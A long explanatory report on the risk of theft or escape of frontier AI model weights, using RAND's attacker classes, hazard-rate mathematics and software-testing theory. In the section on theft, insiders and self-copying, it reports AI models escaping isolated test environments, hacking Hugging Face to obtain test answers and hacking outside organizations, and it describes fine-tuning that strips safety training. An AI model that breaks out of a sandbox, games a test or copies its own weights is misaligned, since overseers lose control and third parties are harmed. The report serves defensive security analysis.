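# Can the yearly risk of catastrophic access to frontier AI model weights keep falling?

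## What catastrophic access to model weights means

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A language model such as GPT or Claude turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Everything the model can do, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a bank's software, depends on its weights. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the best that exists, take up terabytes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access to the models through accounts. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

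Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. The research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model takes computing power, training data and algorithms, but someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together) and enough computing power to run it, both of which are much easier to get. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

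### Why the safeguards stay behind

Some of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model itself. Filters check requests and answers, staff look for abuse, and the company can cap usage, ban an account or block a trick that gets past the rules. These safeguards apply only on the developer's machines, so a copy of the model running elsewhere has none of them.

Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of the limits on deployed systems are of this kind. A copy of the weights includes these safeguards, but whoever holds the copy can weaken or remove them, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety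 training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

Results on Llama 2, a 2023 model, do not settle how well a 2026 model's refusals would hold up. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, says only that the guardrails of open models can sometimes be stripped away. Still, a thief can try as often as the hardware allows, with nobody watching, and has to succeed only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release.

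Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. The owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it, but a developer can't do the same with weights, because the file itself is the valuable thing. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The copy works on machines that the developer cannot reach, and its holder can copy it again. Police might find one copy, but no one could show that it was the last. If the stolen file is encrypted, the thief gains access only by getting the key as well.

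### Theft, insiders and self-copying

Catastrophic access means that someone, or the model itself, controls dangerous weights outside all safeguards and can cause mass harm. Control means being able to run the model and alter it at will. The definition includes the ability to cause mass harm because the leak of a weak model endangers few people.

Outsiders can gain catastrophic access by stealing the weights, whether they break in through software, bribe a supplier or take hardware. Seizure by a state also counts. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover among the ways to obtain weights, and warns that protecting them is much harder for a company if its own country's intelligence services operate against domestic firms.

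An insider is a person or AI agent with authorized access to the systems that hold the weights. An insider can steal the weights, or leave them in place and run the model for a private purpose with the safeguards off. Controls that detect only large data transfers would not detect this private use.

The third possibility is that a model copies itself out. This did not happen in July 2026, but it stopped looking remote. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their guardrails removed, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that the models broke out and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, and that OpenAI took several days to notice. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly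 sealed environments and hacked three organizations, the earliest in April. Neither account mentions copied weights. A developer can stop a model that is sending commands to the internet from the developer's machines by switching those machines off, but this no longer works once the model has copied its weights to somebody else's machines.

Misuse through an ordinary account is a separate problem. A customer who gets a model to help with a crime may do serious damage, but the developer still has the logs, can close the account and can patch the trick for every later user. The same is mostly true of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation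 Attacks* (2026). RAND counts distillation as a way to steal weights, but it produces an imitation with its own weights. Securing the original file does nothing to prevent this, so developers have to limit what accounts can do. This report excludes distillation because it requires these different controls, even though a distilled model good enough to cause mass harm would be just as dangerous as a stolen one.

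### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study behind the figures above. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors (distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources a single operation can draw on. Each class has a matching security level, the protection a system needs to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's July 2026 study of the theft of research ideas, reprinted the five classes unchanged.

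| Attacker class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
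| OC4 | A hundred specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

Higher security levels have stricter requirements but offer weaker assurance. An SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, while for SL5, RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, along with isolation strict enough to change how a data center works. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

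The experts also scored how likely one operation of each class would be to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 percent. These are seven of the 38:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
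| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone inside | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rows show that more capable attackers have more methods available as well as better odds. An amateur has a fair chance of tricking an employee and almost none of bribing one. Planting a job candidate is out of reach for a crime syndicate, has about even odds for an ordinary state operation, and is very likely to work for the most determined one. A company could therefore fix every known software flaw and still face an attacker with several good options. RAND states that extra spending against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

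RAND's experts assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The scores are therefore not the chances of losing a frontier model. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about states. Their opinions on what it takes to stop OC5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures already suffice to the view that no system could seriously hinder such an operation. Because they disagreed so widely, the right-hand columns are better read as a ranking than as measurements.

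The scheme is also limited because none of its 38 methods has the model itself as the attacker, a threat that RAND had less reason to worry about in 2024. In the OC3 class, RAND assumes that insiders have a great deal of access but far less skill and money than a criminal gang. A frontier model working as an agent can have both the access and the skill. Perrigo writes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face used a never-before-seen exploit.

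### What has become public

No one had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND, writing almost two years earlier, counted at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not a theft. Models of that generation were too weak for either leak to count as catastrophic, but the leaks show that weights can get out permanently without sophisticated espionage.

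No confirmed theft of weights appears to have come to light in 2026 either, although there were several similar incidents. People without authorization used Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes the company as having no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A hidden microphone is poorly suited to stealing terabytes of data. It is better suited to stealing ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to protect than weights because a short conversation can convey them. The case matters for weight security mainly because, if the charge is true, an insider was willing to act against the company.

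The companies may know more than they have published. Around the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for everything they had on hostile attempts to obtain their weights, according to *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The brief describes direct theft of complete weights as still fairly rare, which is weaker than saying it has never happened.

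The clean record is somewhat reassuring about criminals, because a gang that had stolen a leading model would probably try to sell it or use it, and people would notice. The record is much less informative about states. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never learns of the vast majority of the top state operations they know about. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft because it would still have its own file.

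### Where the leading companies stand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a level of protection that corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment.

Recent outside assessments are no more favorable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* story of December 4, 2026, in which two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The account is secondhand and neither company has endorsed the rating, but it is consistent with what the more forthcoming developers say they aim for. If the rating is right, two of the companies with the most capable models can probably keep out criminals but cannot count on keeping out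 a competent intelligence service.

The SL5 Task Force wants to close that gap. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, with about fifty participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and government. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's goal of giving American labs the option, "in the coming years", to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The group is drafting a technical standard and building prototypes. It expects that on the present path SL5 will arrive only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, so the most valuable weights yet made would be less well protected for some time.

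### Yearly risk and cumulative risk

RAND's scores describe one operation against one target. Someone responsible for guarding a model also needs to know the yearly risk, which is the chance that catastrophic access happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. It depends on how often attackers try as well as how often they succeed. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year across all their targets, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Yearly risk can also change even if the defenses don't, because a model that becomes more valuable attracts better attackers and new hacking tools make old methods cheaper.

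Cumulative risk is the chance that catastrophic access has happened at least once by a given date. It can be high even when the yearly risk is low. If a house on a flood plain has a one in a hundred chance of flooding each year, the owner can reasonably expect any given year to be dry. But the chance of at least one flood is about one in four over a thirty-year mortgage, and well over half over a century. If the town raises the levee every year, each year's chance is smaller than the last. The cumulative risk still grows, but if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough, the total levels off and the house may well stay dry for good. If the yearly chance shrinks too slowly, the house will eventually flood. Escaped weights can't be recovered the way a flooded house can be repaired, so a low yearly risk is not enough, and it matters a lot whether that risk is rising or falling.

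## How fast the yearly risk has to fall

For weights to stay safe for thirty years, they have to get through each of those years in turn. If the yearly risk in the first year is h₁, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − h₁. The chance of getting through the second year as well is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), because h₂ is the risk in year two if nothing happened in year one. After n years, the chance that catastrophic access has never happened is

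S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S. If the yearly risk is the same number r every year, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this formula to human extinction. Much of the theory comes from research on extinction, which is also permanent and can happen only once.

### The area under the hazard curve

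A theft can happen on any day of the year, so it is often easier to treat the risk as continuous. Plot the yearly risk against time, and the result is the hazard curve. Over a very short time, the chance of survival shrinks by the height of the curve times the length of that time, as a fraction of whatever chance was left. Radioactive decay follows the same equation, and the solution is

S = exp(−A)

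where A is the area under the hazard curve up to the date in question. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on the pacing of AI development, gives a simple case. A risk of 1 percent a month for a year makes an area of 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The answer is a little below 12 percent because the event can happen only once. An area of 0.69 gives even odds, and an area of 3 gives 95 percent. The area can grow without limit, while the cumulative risk can only approach 100 percent.

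The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that survival over the very long run is possible only if the total area under the yearly risk curve, out to infinity, is finite. The area is infinite if the risk levels off at any value above zero or falls toward zero too slowly. If the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/tᵏ, where t is the number of years, the area is finite only when k is greater than 1.

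In the borderline case, where the yearly risk falls as 1/t, catastrophic access is still certain in the end, even though the risk in any late year is tiny. Each doubling of the elapsed time adds about the same area under the curve of yearly risk, so the area grows without limit. For example, the years from 50 to 100 add about as much as the years from 500 to 1,000, because the later period has a tenth of the yearly risk but ten times as many years.

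### Four curves that start at 2 percent

Suppose the risk for some set of weights is 2 percent in the first year. This number is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. The table shows the cumulative risk for four ways the yearly risk might change after that.

| Yearly risk | In year 30 | Cumulative: 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
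| Stays constant | 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Falls as 1/√t | 0.37% | 10% | 17.5% | 31% | 71% | 100% |
| Falls as 1/t | 0.07% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 14% | 100% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 0.09% | 12% | 17.5% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Only the risk that falls by 10 percent a year leaves the weights any chance of staying safe forever. In *Survival Strategies*, a paper on how to preserve data indefinitely, Eubanks (2008) converts all future risk into "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would carry the same total risk. A decline of 10 percent a year gives ten years at risk, so all future years together are about as dangerous as ten years at the starting 2 percent.

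Over a century, however, the 1/t curve does better, with a cumulative risk of 10 percent, compared with 18 percent for the 10 percent decline. Its yearly risk drops steeply at the start, to 1 percent in year two and 0.5 percent in year four. By the time the yearly risk under the 10 percent decline is as low as the 1/t curve's, most of its cumulative risk has already built up. The 1/t curve does eventually lead to certain compromise, but it would need about 12,800 years to reach a cumulative risk of 18 percent and around 600 trillion years to reach 50 percent, so this hardly matters to anyone guarding a model.

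Two curves can look almost the same over any period people plan for and still get different results on the finite-area test. If the yearly risk fell as 1/t to the power 1.1 instead of 1/t, the cumulative risk after a century would be 8 percent instead of 10 percent. Over unlimited time, though, it would level off at 19 percent, while under the 1/t curve it would approach 100 percent. No record of security incidents will ever be long enough to show which of the two curves the risk is following.

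Over decades, the early level of the risk matters as much as the limit. On the 1/√t curve, halving the first-year risk to 1 percent cuts the hundred-year total from 31 percent to 17 percent. Anders Sandberg reaches the same conclusion about extinction in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, where he finds that reducing the hazard rate early improves the outlook at a later date more than an equal reduction made later. If the yearly risk stays at 2 percent for ten years before it begins to fall by 10 percent a year, the eventual total is 33 percent, compared with 18 percent if the fall begins immediately. This is relevant because the SL5 Task Force expects the strongest protection to arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

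If the yearly risk starts at 2 percent, it has to fall by about 19 percent a year to keep the total risk below 10 percent forever, and by about 39 percent a year to keep it below 5 percent. Keeping the total below 2 percent requires a lower starting risk, however steep the decline, because the first year alone contributes 2 percent.

Thorstad warns that people who state goals as cumulative risk can easily underestimate how much the risk per period has to change. In the weights example, if the yearly risk is constant, cutting the hundred-year total from 87 percent to 10 percent requires cutting the yearly risk from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent, a factor of 19.

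### Adding risks from several sources

The section so far has used a single hazard curve, but someone could gain access to the weights through a software flaw, a bribed employee or a government order. If these sources of risk are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Multiplying these chances is equivalent to adding the areas under the hazard curves. When the yearly risks are small, the total risk for a year is close to their sum.

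Adding even a small constant source of risk greatly raises the long-run total. Suppose one source starts at 2 percent a year and falls by 10 percent a year, while another stays at 0.2 percent a year, such as the chance that an armed group or a government takes the servers. In the first year the constant source is one eleventh of the total, and a security team might reasonably ignore it. It overtakes the falling source in year 23 and makes up about 95 percent of the yearly risk by year 50. It raises the cumulative risk over thirty years from 17.5 to 22 percent, and over a hundred years from 18 to 33 percent. The cumulative risk also no longer levels off, and it reaches 89 percent after a thousand years.

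Adding the constant source has a larger effect on the 1/t curve, cutting the time to even odds from 600 trillion years to 284 years. By then, work on the falling source would make almost no difference. A team that wants to keep the total risk low over a long period has to look for whatever part of the risk is not falling, even if that part is small today.

Eubanks applies this to backups, showing that a single hard drive with a constant chance of failure will eventually lose its data, but that adding one independent copy a year, and replacing any that fail, gives the data a chance of lasting forever. Backups help because only one copy has to survive, whereas every additional copy of model weights adds risk, because a leak of any one copy ends their secrecy.

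Eubanks's arithmetic carries over to layers of defense if a thief has to get through all of them. Suppose each layer has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and the company repairs any that fail and adds an equally good layer every year. If the failures are independent, the yearly risk is 2 percent in the first year, 0.04 percent in the second and 0.0008 percent in the third, and the total over all time is barely above 2 percent. But a single event can defeat several layers at once, such as the theft of an administrator account that opens every layer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If there is a 0.2 percent chance of one each year, the total risk after a century is about 20 percent, no matter how many layers the company has added. Eubanks makes the same point with the example of a comet that could destroy every copy at once. If the yearly chance of that is constant, the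 chance of lasting forever goes back to zero.

The number of companies matters too. If five companies each have a 2 percent yearly risk, together they have a 9.6 percent chance of losing at least one set of weights in the first year. If nothing improves, the chance is 95 percent after thirty years. Suppose instead that security improves everywhere, so that each company's risk in year t is 2 percent divided by t, but the number of companies holding dangerous weights starts at one and grows by one each year. In year ten, ten companies each have a risk of 0.2 percent. The combined risk is about 2 percent every year, so the chance of at least one loss reaches 45 percent after thirty years, even though each company's risk keeps falling.

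If each company's risk falls faster, the total yearly risk can keep falling even as the number of companies grows. For example, if each company's risk falls by 10 percent a year and the number of companies grows by 10 percent a year, the total falls by 1 percent a year. The yearly risks still add up to a finite sum, but the cumulative risk passes 40 percent within thirty years and eventually approaches about 86 percent. These calculations assume that the companies fail independently. If several of them depend on the same supplier, the chance of at least one theft is somewhat lower, but one flaw in the supplier's product could expose all of them at once.

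Some of the risk comes from particular events rather than the passage of time. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. Gan writes about loss of control over AI, but the distinction also applies to weights. Guarding a finished file carries risk for every month the file exists. Training a new model, copying its weights to another data center or giving a partner access carries risk each time, however long the company waits in between. A company that releases models twice as often therefore takes on twice as much step risk per year, even if its procedures are as good as before.

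### Whether to expect a decline

The mathematics shows how fast the risk has to fall, but gives no reason to expect that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect this of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They argue that richer societies buy more safety.

In the model, a planner divides a society's output between consumption and safety. Technology grows at a constant rate and makes the world more dangerous unless the planner spends on safety. While people are poor, more consumption is worth so much to them that the planner spends nothing on safety, and the yearly risk rises. As they get richer, further consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety and the risk starts to fall. In a simulation with typical economic parameters and a yearly risk of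 0.1 percent today, the risk peaks around the middle of this century and then falls exponentially, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent.

Two conditions have to hold for this to work. First, safety spending has to be effective enough that the risk would fall if a society kept its consumption constant and put all of its new wealth into safety. Second, the value of extra consumption has to fall quickly enough as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure how quickly it falls with a parameter, γ, which has to be greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the planner's best policy makes the risk fall as 1/t, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level. They cite several economic studies to support values above 1 and use 1.5 in their simulation.

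Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown such a decline to be likely. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which the risk drops to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad argues that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are too high unless this hypothesis is true. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defense, and they offer their economic model as an attempt at one. Thorstad criticized the version of the model in an earlier draft of their paper, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version withstands the criticism.

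Their result about richer societies assumes that the planner chooses the best policy, and they cite research by Shulman and Thornley arguing that real policy on existential risk is far from the best. An AI company also has less incentive than the planner to reduce the risk, because it pays the whole cost of its security, while most of the loss would fall on other people if someone used stolen weights to cause mass harm. In a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. This objection seems strong for frontier AI, where the companies are among the richest in the world and are racing each other.

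Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves steadily but survival can still be impossible. They write the yearly risk as the product of a danger that grows with technology and a safety factor that shrinks as 1/t². The area is finite if the danger grows more slowly than t, but infinite if it grows faster, even with the same safety factor. For weights, the danger would include the value of the stolen model and the skill of the attackers, and AI is raising both. A company could therefore cut its vulnerabilities every year on schedule and still face an infinite area because the danger grew too fast.

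One reply to Thorstad is that advanced technology could make protection stable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on Thorstad's work, argues that a constant yearly risk is the wrong model for some dangers. The risk from the arrival of superintelligent AI, for example, might not persist if humanity survives it. A benign superintelligence with a lasting advantage over its competitors might also neutralize other threats permanently. Stable protection for weights would require security systems that keep improving without depending on tired or corruptible people, and that hold off hostile AI as well as human thieves.

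The essay suggests, as a subjective judgment, a probability of 5 or 10 percent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. That is enough to show that the distant future deserves some consideration, which is the essay's purpose, but it is too low to reassure anyone protecting model weights. If stable protection were the only way to make the area finite, the weights would have at most a 10 percent chance of staying safe forever. The reply is stronger if the weights need protection only for a limited time, which is possible because the model might stop being dangerous.

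A measure of how much risk a given amount of security work removes would settle the matter for weights. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard AI safety research removes, either. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times an assumed safety limit if no safety research were done. Researchers would have to halve the risk 5.8 times to reach the limit, which would take at least 17.2 months if all of a company's computing power went to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take twice as long. The scenario rests on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and a security team has even less evidence to work from. A decline of 10 percent a year means halving the risk every 6.6 years, and the team has no data to tell whether it can do that.

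### What a record without theft proves

No confirmed theft of frontier weights has become public, but the record is too short to show much about the yearly risk. Five companies guarding frontier weights for four years make twenty company-years. If each company had a yearly risk of 14 percent, the chance of no theft in that time would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean record of this length excludes only yearly risks above about 14 percent. At a constant yearly risk of 14 percent, a single company would reach even odds of a theft in less than five years.

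For longer records, statisticians use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its probability at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. Excluding a yearly risk of 2 percent therefore takes about 150 company-years without a theft, or thirty years for five companies. Excluding 0.2 percent takes about 1,500 company-years. The present record also does little to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. Twenty company-years without a theft have a 96 percent chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 0.2 percent and a 67 percent chance if it is 2 percent, so someone unsure between the two should barely change their mind.

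The years without a catastrophic theft may not be comparable. A company that guarded a weak model in 2023 probably attracted fewer capable thieves than one that guards a much stronger model in 2026, so the early years provide little evidence about the present risk.

A clean record also lowers the estimated risk even when security has not improved. Suppose a company's true yearly risk is fixed at either 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The observer's estimate for the coming year is the average, about 5 percent. After twenty years without a theft, the observer has good reason to think the risk is 0.1 percent, because a company with a 10 percent yearly risk would have had only a 12 percent chance of going that long without one. The estimate is now 1.2 percent.

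With a wider range of possibilities, the estimate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of clean years. Someone who starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely should estimate the risk at 1/(n + 2) after n clean years, a rule Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. That gives 8.3 percent after ten years, 4.5 percent after twenty and 2.4 percent after forty. This pattern is related to the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the effect arises naturally with a constant hazard rate, or even a rising one, as long as the size of the rate is uncertain, although people often take it as a sign that the rate is falling.

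The estimated yearly risk of theft could fall as 1/t because security is improving, or only because more time has passed without an observed theft. The fall is a good reason for more confidence, but not for thinking that a particular control is working or that a new company with the same controls would be equally safe.

Uncertainty about the rate affects long-range forecasts in a similar way. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses two estimates of the yearly risk of extinction: 0.1 percent, from the *Stern Review* on climate change, and a figure at least ten times lower, from Yew-Kwang Ng. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.01 percent, the chance is about 37 percent. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 percent. Averaging the rates first gives only 0.4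 percent. Nearly all of the 18 percent comes from the lower rate, because humanity is so unlikely to last that long at the higher one.

### Thefts that nobody notices

All of this assumes that someone would notice a theft. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Both questions matter for weights too, because twenty company-years is a small sample and the long-hidden intrusions that RAND describes suggest that detection is poor against the attackers who matter most.

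If companies detect and disclose only half of all thefts, the clean record of twenty company-years excludes yearly risks above 28 percent instead of 14. If they disclose one in five, the limit is about 70 percent. If they disclose one in ten, the record excludes nothing, because even if every company lost its weights every year, the chance of seeing no disclosed theft would still be too high to meet the 95 percent standard. Slow detection weakens the evidence further, since a theft from last year may not come to light until 2029. The record is therefore least informative about the most recent years, when the models are most valuable.

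*Missing data as data* uses burglary reports to illustrate the problem. If 99 percent of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare. If only 10 percent answer and none reports a burglary, the evidence is much weaker. The public record on weight theft is closer to the survey with few responses.

### Better ways to measure the risk

It is better to estimate the yearly risk from near misses than to wait for thefts, which are less frequent and may be irreversible. A company can count how often intruders get through its first layer of security and how many of them reach the systems next to the weights, and it can record what stopped them. If three intruders a year reach those systems, and each has a one in fifty chance of taking the weights, the yearly risk is about 6 percent.

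Such counts are easy to misread. An intruder who has beaten the first layer is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to beat the next one than tests against ordinary attackers would suggest. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates therefore underestimates the chance that an intruder gets through all of them. A rise in reported near misses can also mean that detection has improved, and a company that punished its security team for the rise would soon get fewer reports without reducing the risk.

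Test attacks can supply the missing one-in-fifty figure. A company hires skilled attackers, or sets AI agents to the task, and records how often they succeed, how long they need and which step holds them up. It can repeat a test hundreds of times, whereas each year of operation adds only one company-year of data. To convert the success rate per attempt into a yearly risk, the company also needs the number of serious attempts per year. At a 1 percent success rate, thirty independent attempts a year make a yearly risk of 26 percent. No hired team can match an OC5 operation, so these tests are most informative about criminals and ordinary state groups.

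A company can also test its detection by having staff try to move harmless files the size of a set of weights out of the data center without telling the people who monitor the network. If the monitors catch nine attempts out of ten, the company knows roughly how far it can trust its clean record as evidence that attackers using the same methods haven't succeeded. OpenAI's delay in noticing the July 2026 breakout is an unplanned measurement of detection.

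Audits can cover what attacks do not reach. An auditor can count the copies of the weights, the people and AI agents with access, and the days that known flaws stay unfixed, and can check whether these numbers fall from year to year. Turning them into a yearly risk takes judgment. Gan notes the same difficulty with a legal limit on catastrophic risk, because outside assessors would have to judge the hazard itself, while a rule about computing power requires them only to check how a company uses its chips. If auditors published their yearly risk estimates in advance, others could at least compare them with the near misses that follow.

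## Whether software flaws run out

The servers that hold a frontier model's weights also run an operating system, network software, drivers for the AI chips and the programs that answer customers' requests. All of this code contains mistakes. Most only make a program crash or give a wrong result, but some are security flaws, which let someone who sends the right input read data or run commands without permission. An exploit is a working method for using such a flaw.

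Reaching the weights would probably take several exploits. An attacker might start with a web page that an engineer at the company opens. A flaw in the browser lets the attacker's code run, but only inside a sandbox, a process that can't touch the rest of the computer. A flaw in the sandbox lets the code out, and the attacker can then copy the cookies that keep the engineer signed in to the company's systems. From there, the attacker exploits more flaws, in one server after another, to reach the weights. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a single serious flaw is usually not enough to take over even Firefox.

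Once a company installs the fix for a software flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it. If programmers fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones, attackers have to search longer for each way in, and the yearly risk from software should fall. How fast it falls depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find.

### Why the failure rate falls only as k/t

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how fast testing improves a large program. They start with a single flaw that each random test has a chance E of triggering. After t tests, the chance that the flaw is still hidden is

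e^(−Et)

which falls exponentially. A flaw that shows up in one test in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 tests and less than a 0.01 percent chance of surviving 10,000. If every flaw were like this one, 10,000 tests would remove nearly all of them.

Some real flaws show up far more often than others. The table shows six hypothetical flaws, each ten times rarer than the one above it.

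| The flaw shows up once in | Chance it is still hidden after 100 tests | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 100 tests | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 tests | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 10,000 tests | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 tests | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 tests | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Chance that the next test fails | 0.47% | 0.047% | 0.0047% |

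Ten times as many tests make the program only ten times as reliable. After 1,000 tests, most of the remaining failures come from the flaw that shows up once in 1,000 tests, because testing has removed the more common flaws and the rarer ones hardly ever appear. After 10,000 tests, most come from the flaw that shows up once in 10,000 tests. The failure rate after t tests is about k/t, where k is a constant (0.47 in this example). The number of flaws falls even more slowly, since each tenfold increase in testing removes only about one of the six.

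The result doesn't depend on such even spacing. Suppose programmers fix each flaw as soon as a test reveals it and add no new ones. Then the number of fixed flaws, k, equals the number of failures so far. Because the failure rate has been falling all along, it must now be below its average so far, which is k/t. And k can't exceed the number of flaws the program had at the start. Brady and colleagues use methods from thermodynamics to argue that a large program's failure rate stays close to this limit over a very wide range, from the point where tests outnumber the original flaws until they begin to cover all possible inputs. If they are right, testing improves a large program about as slowly as it could.

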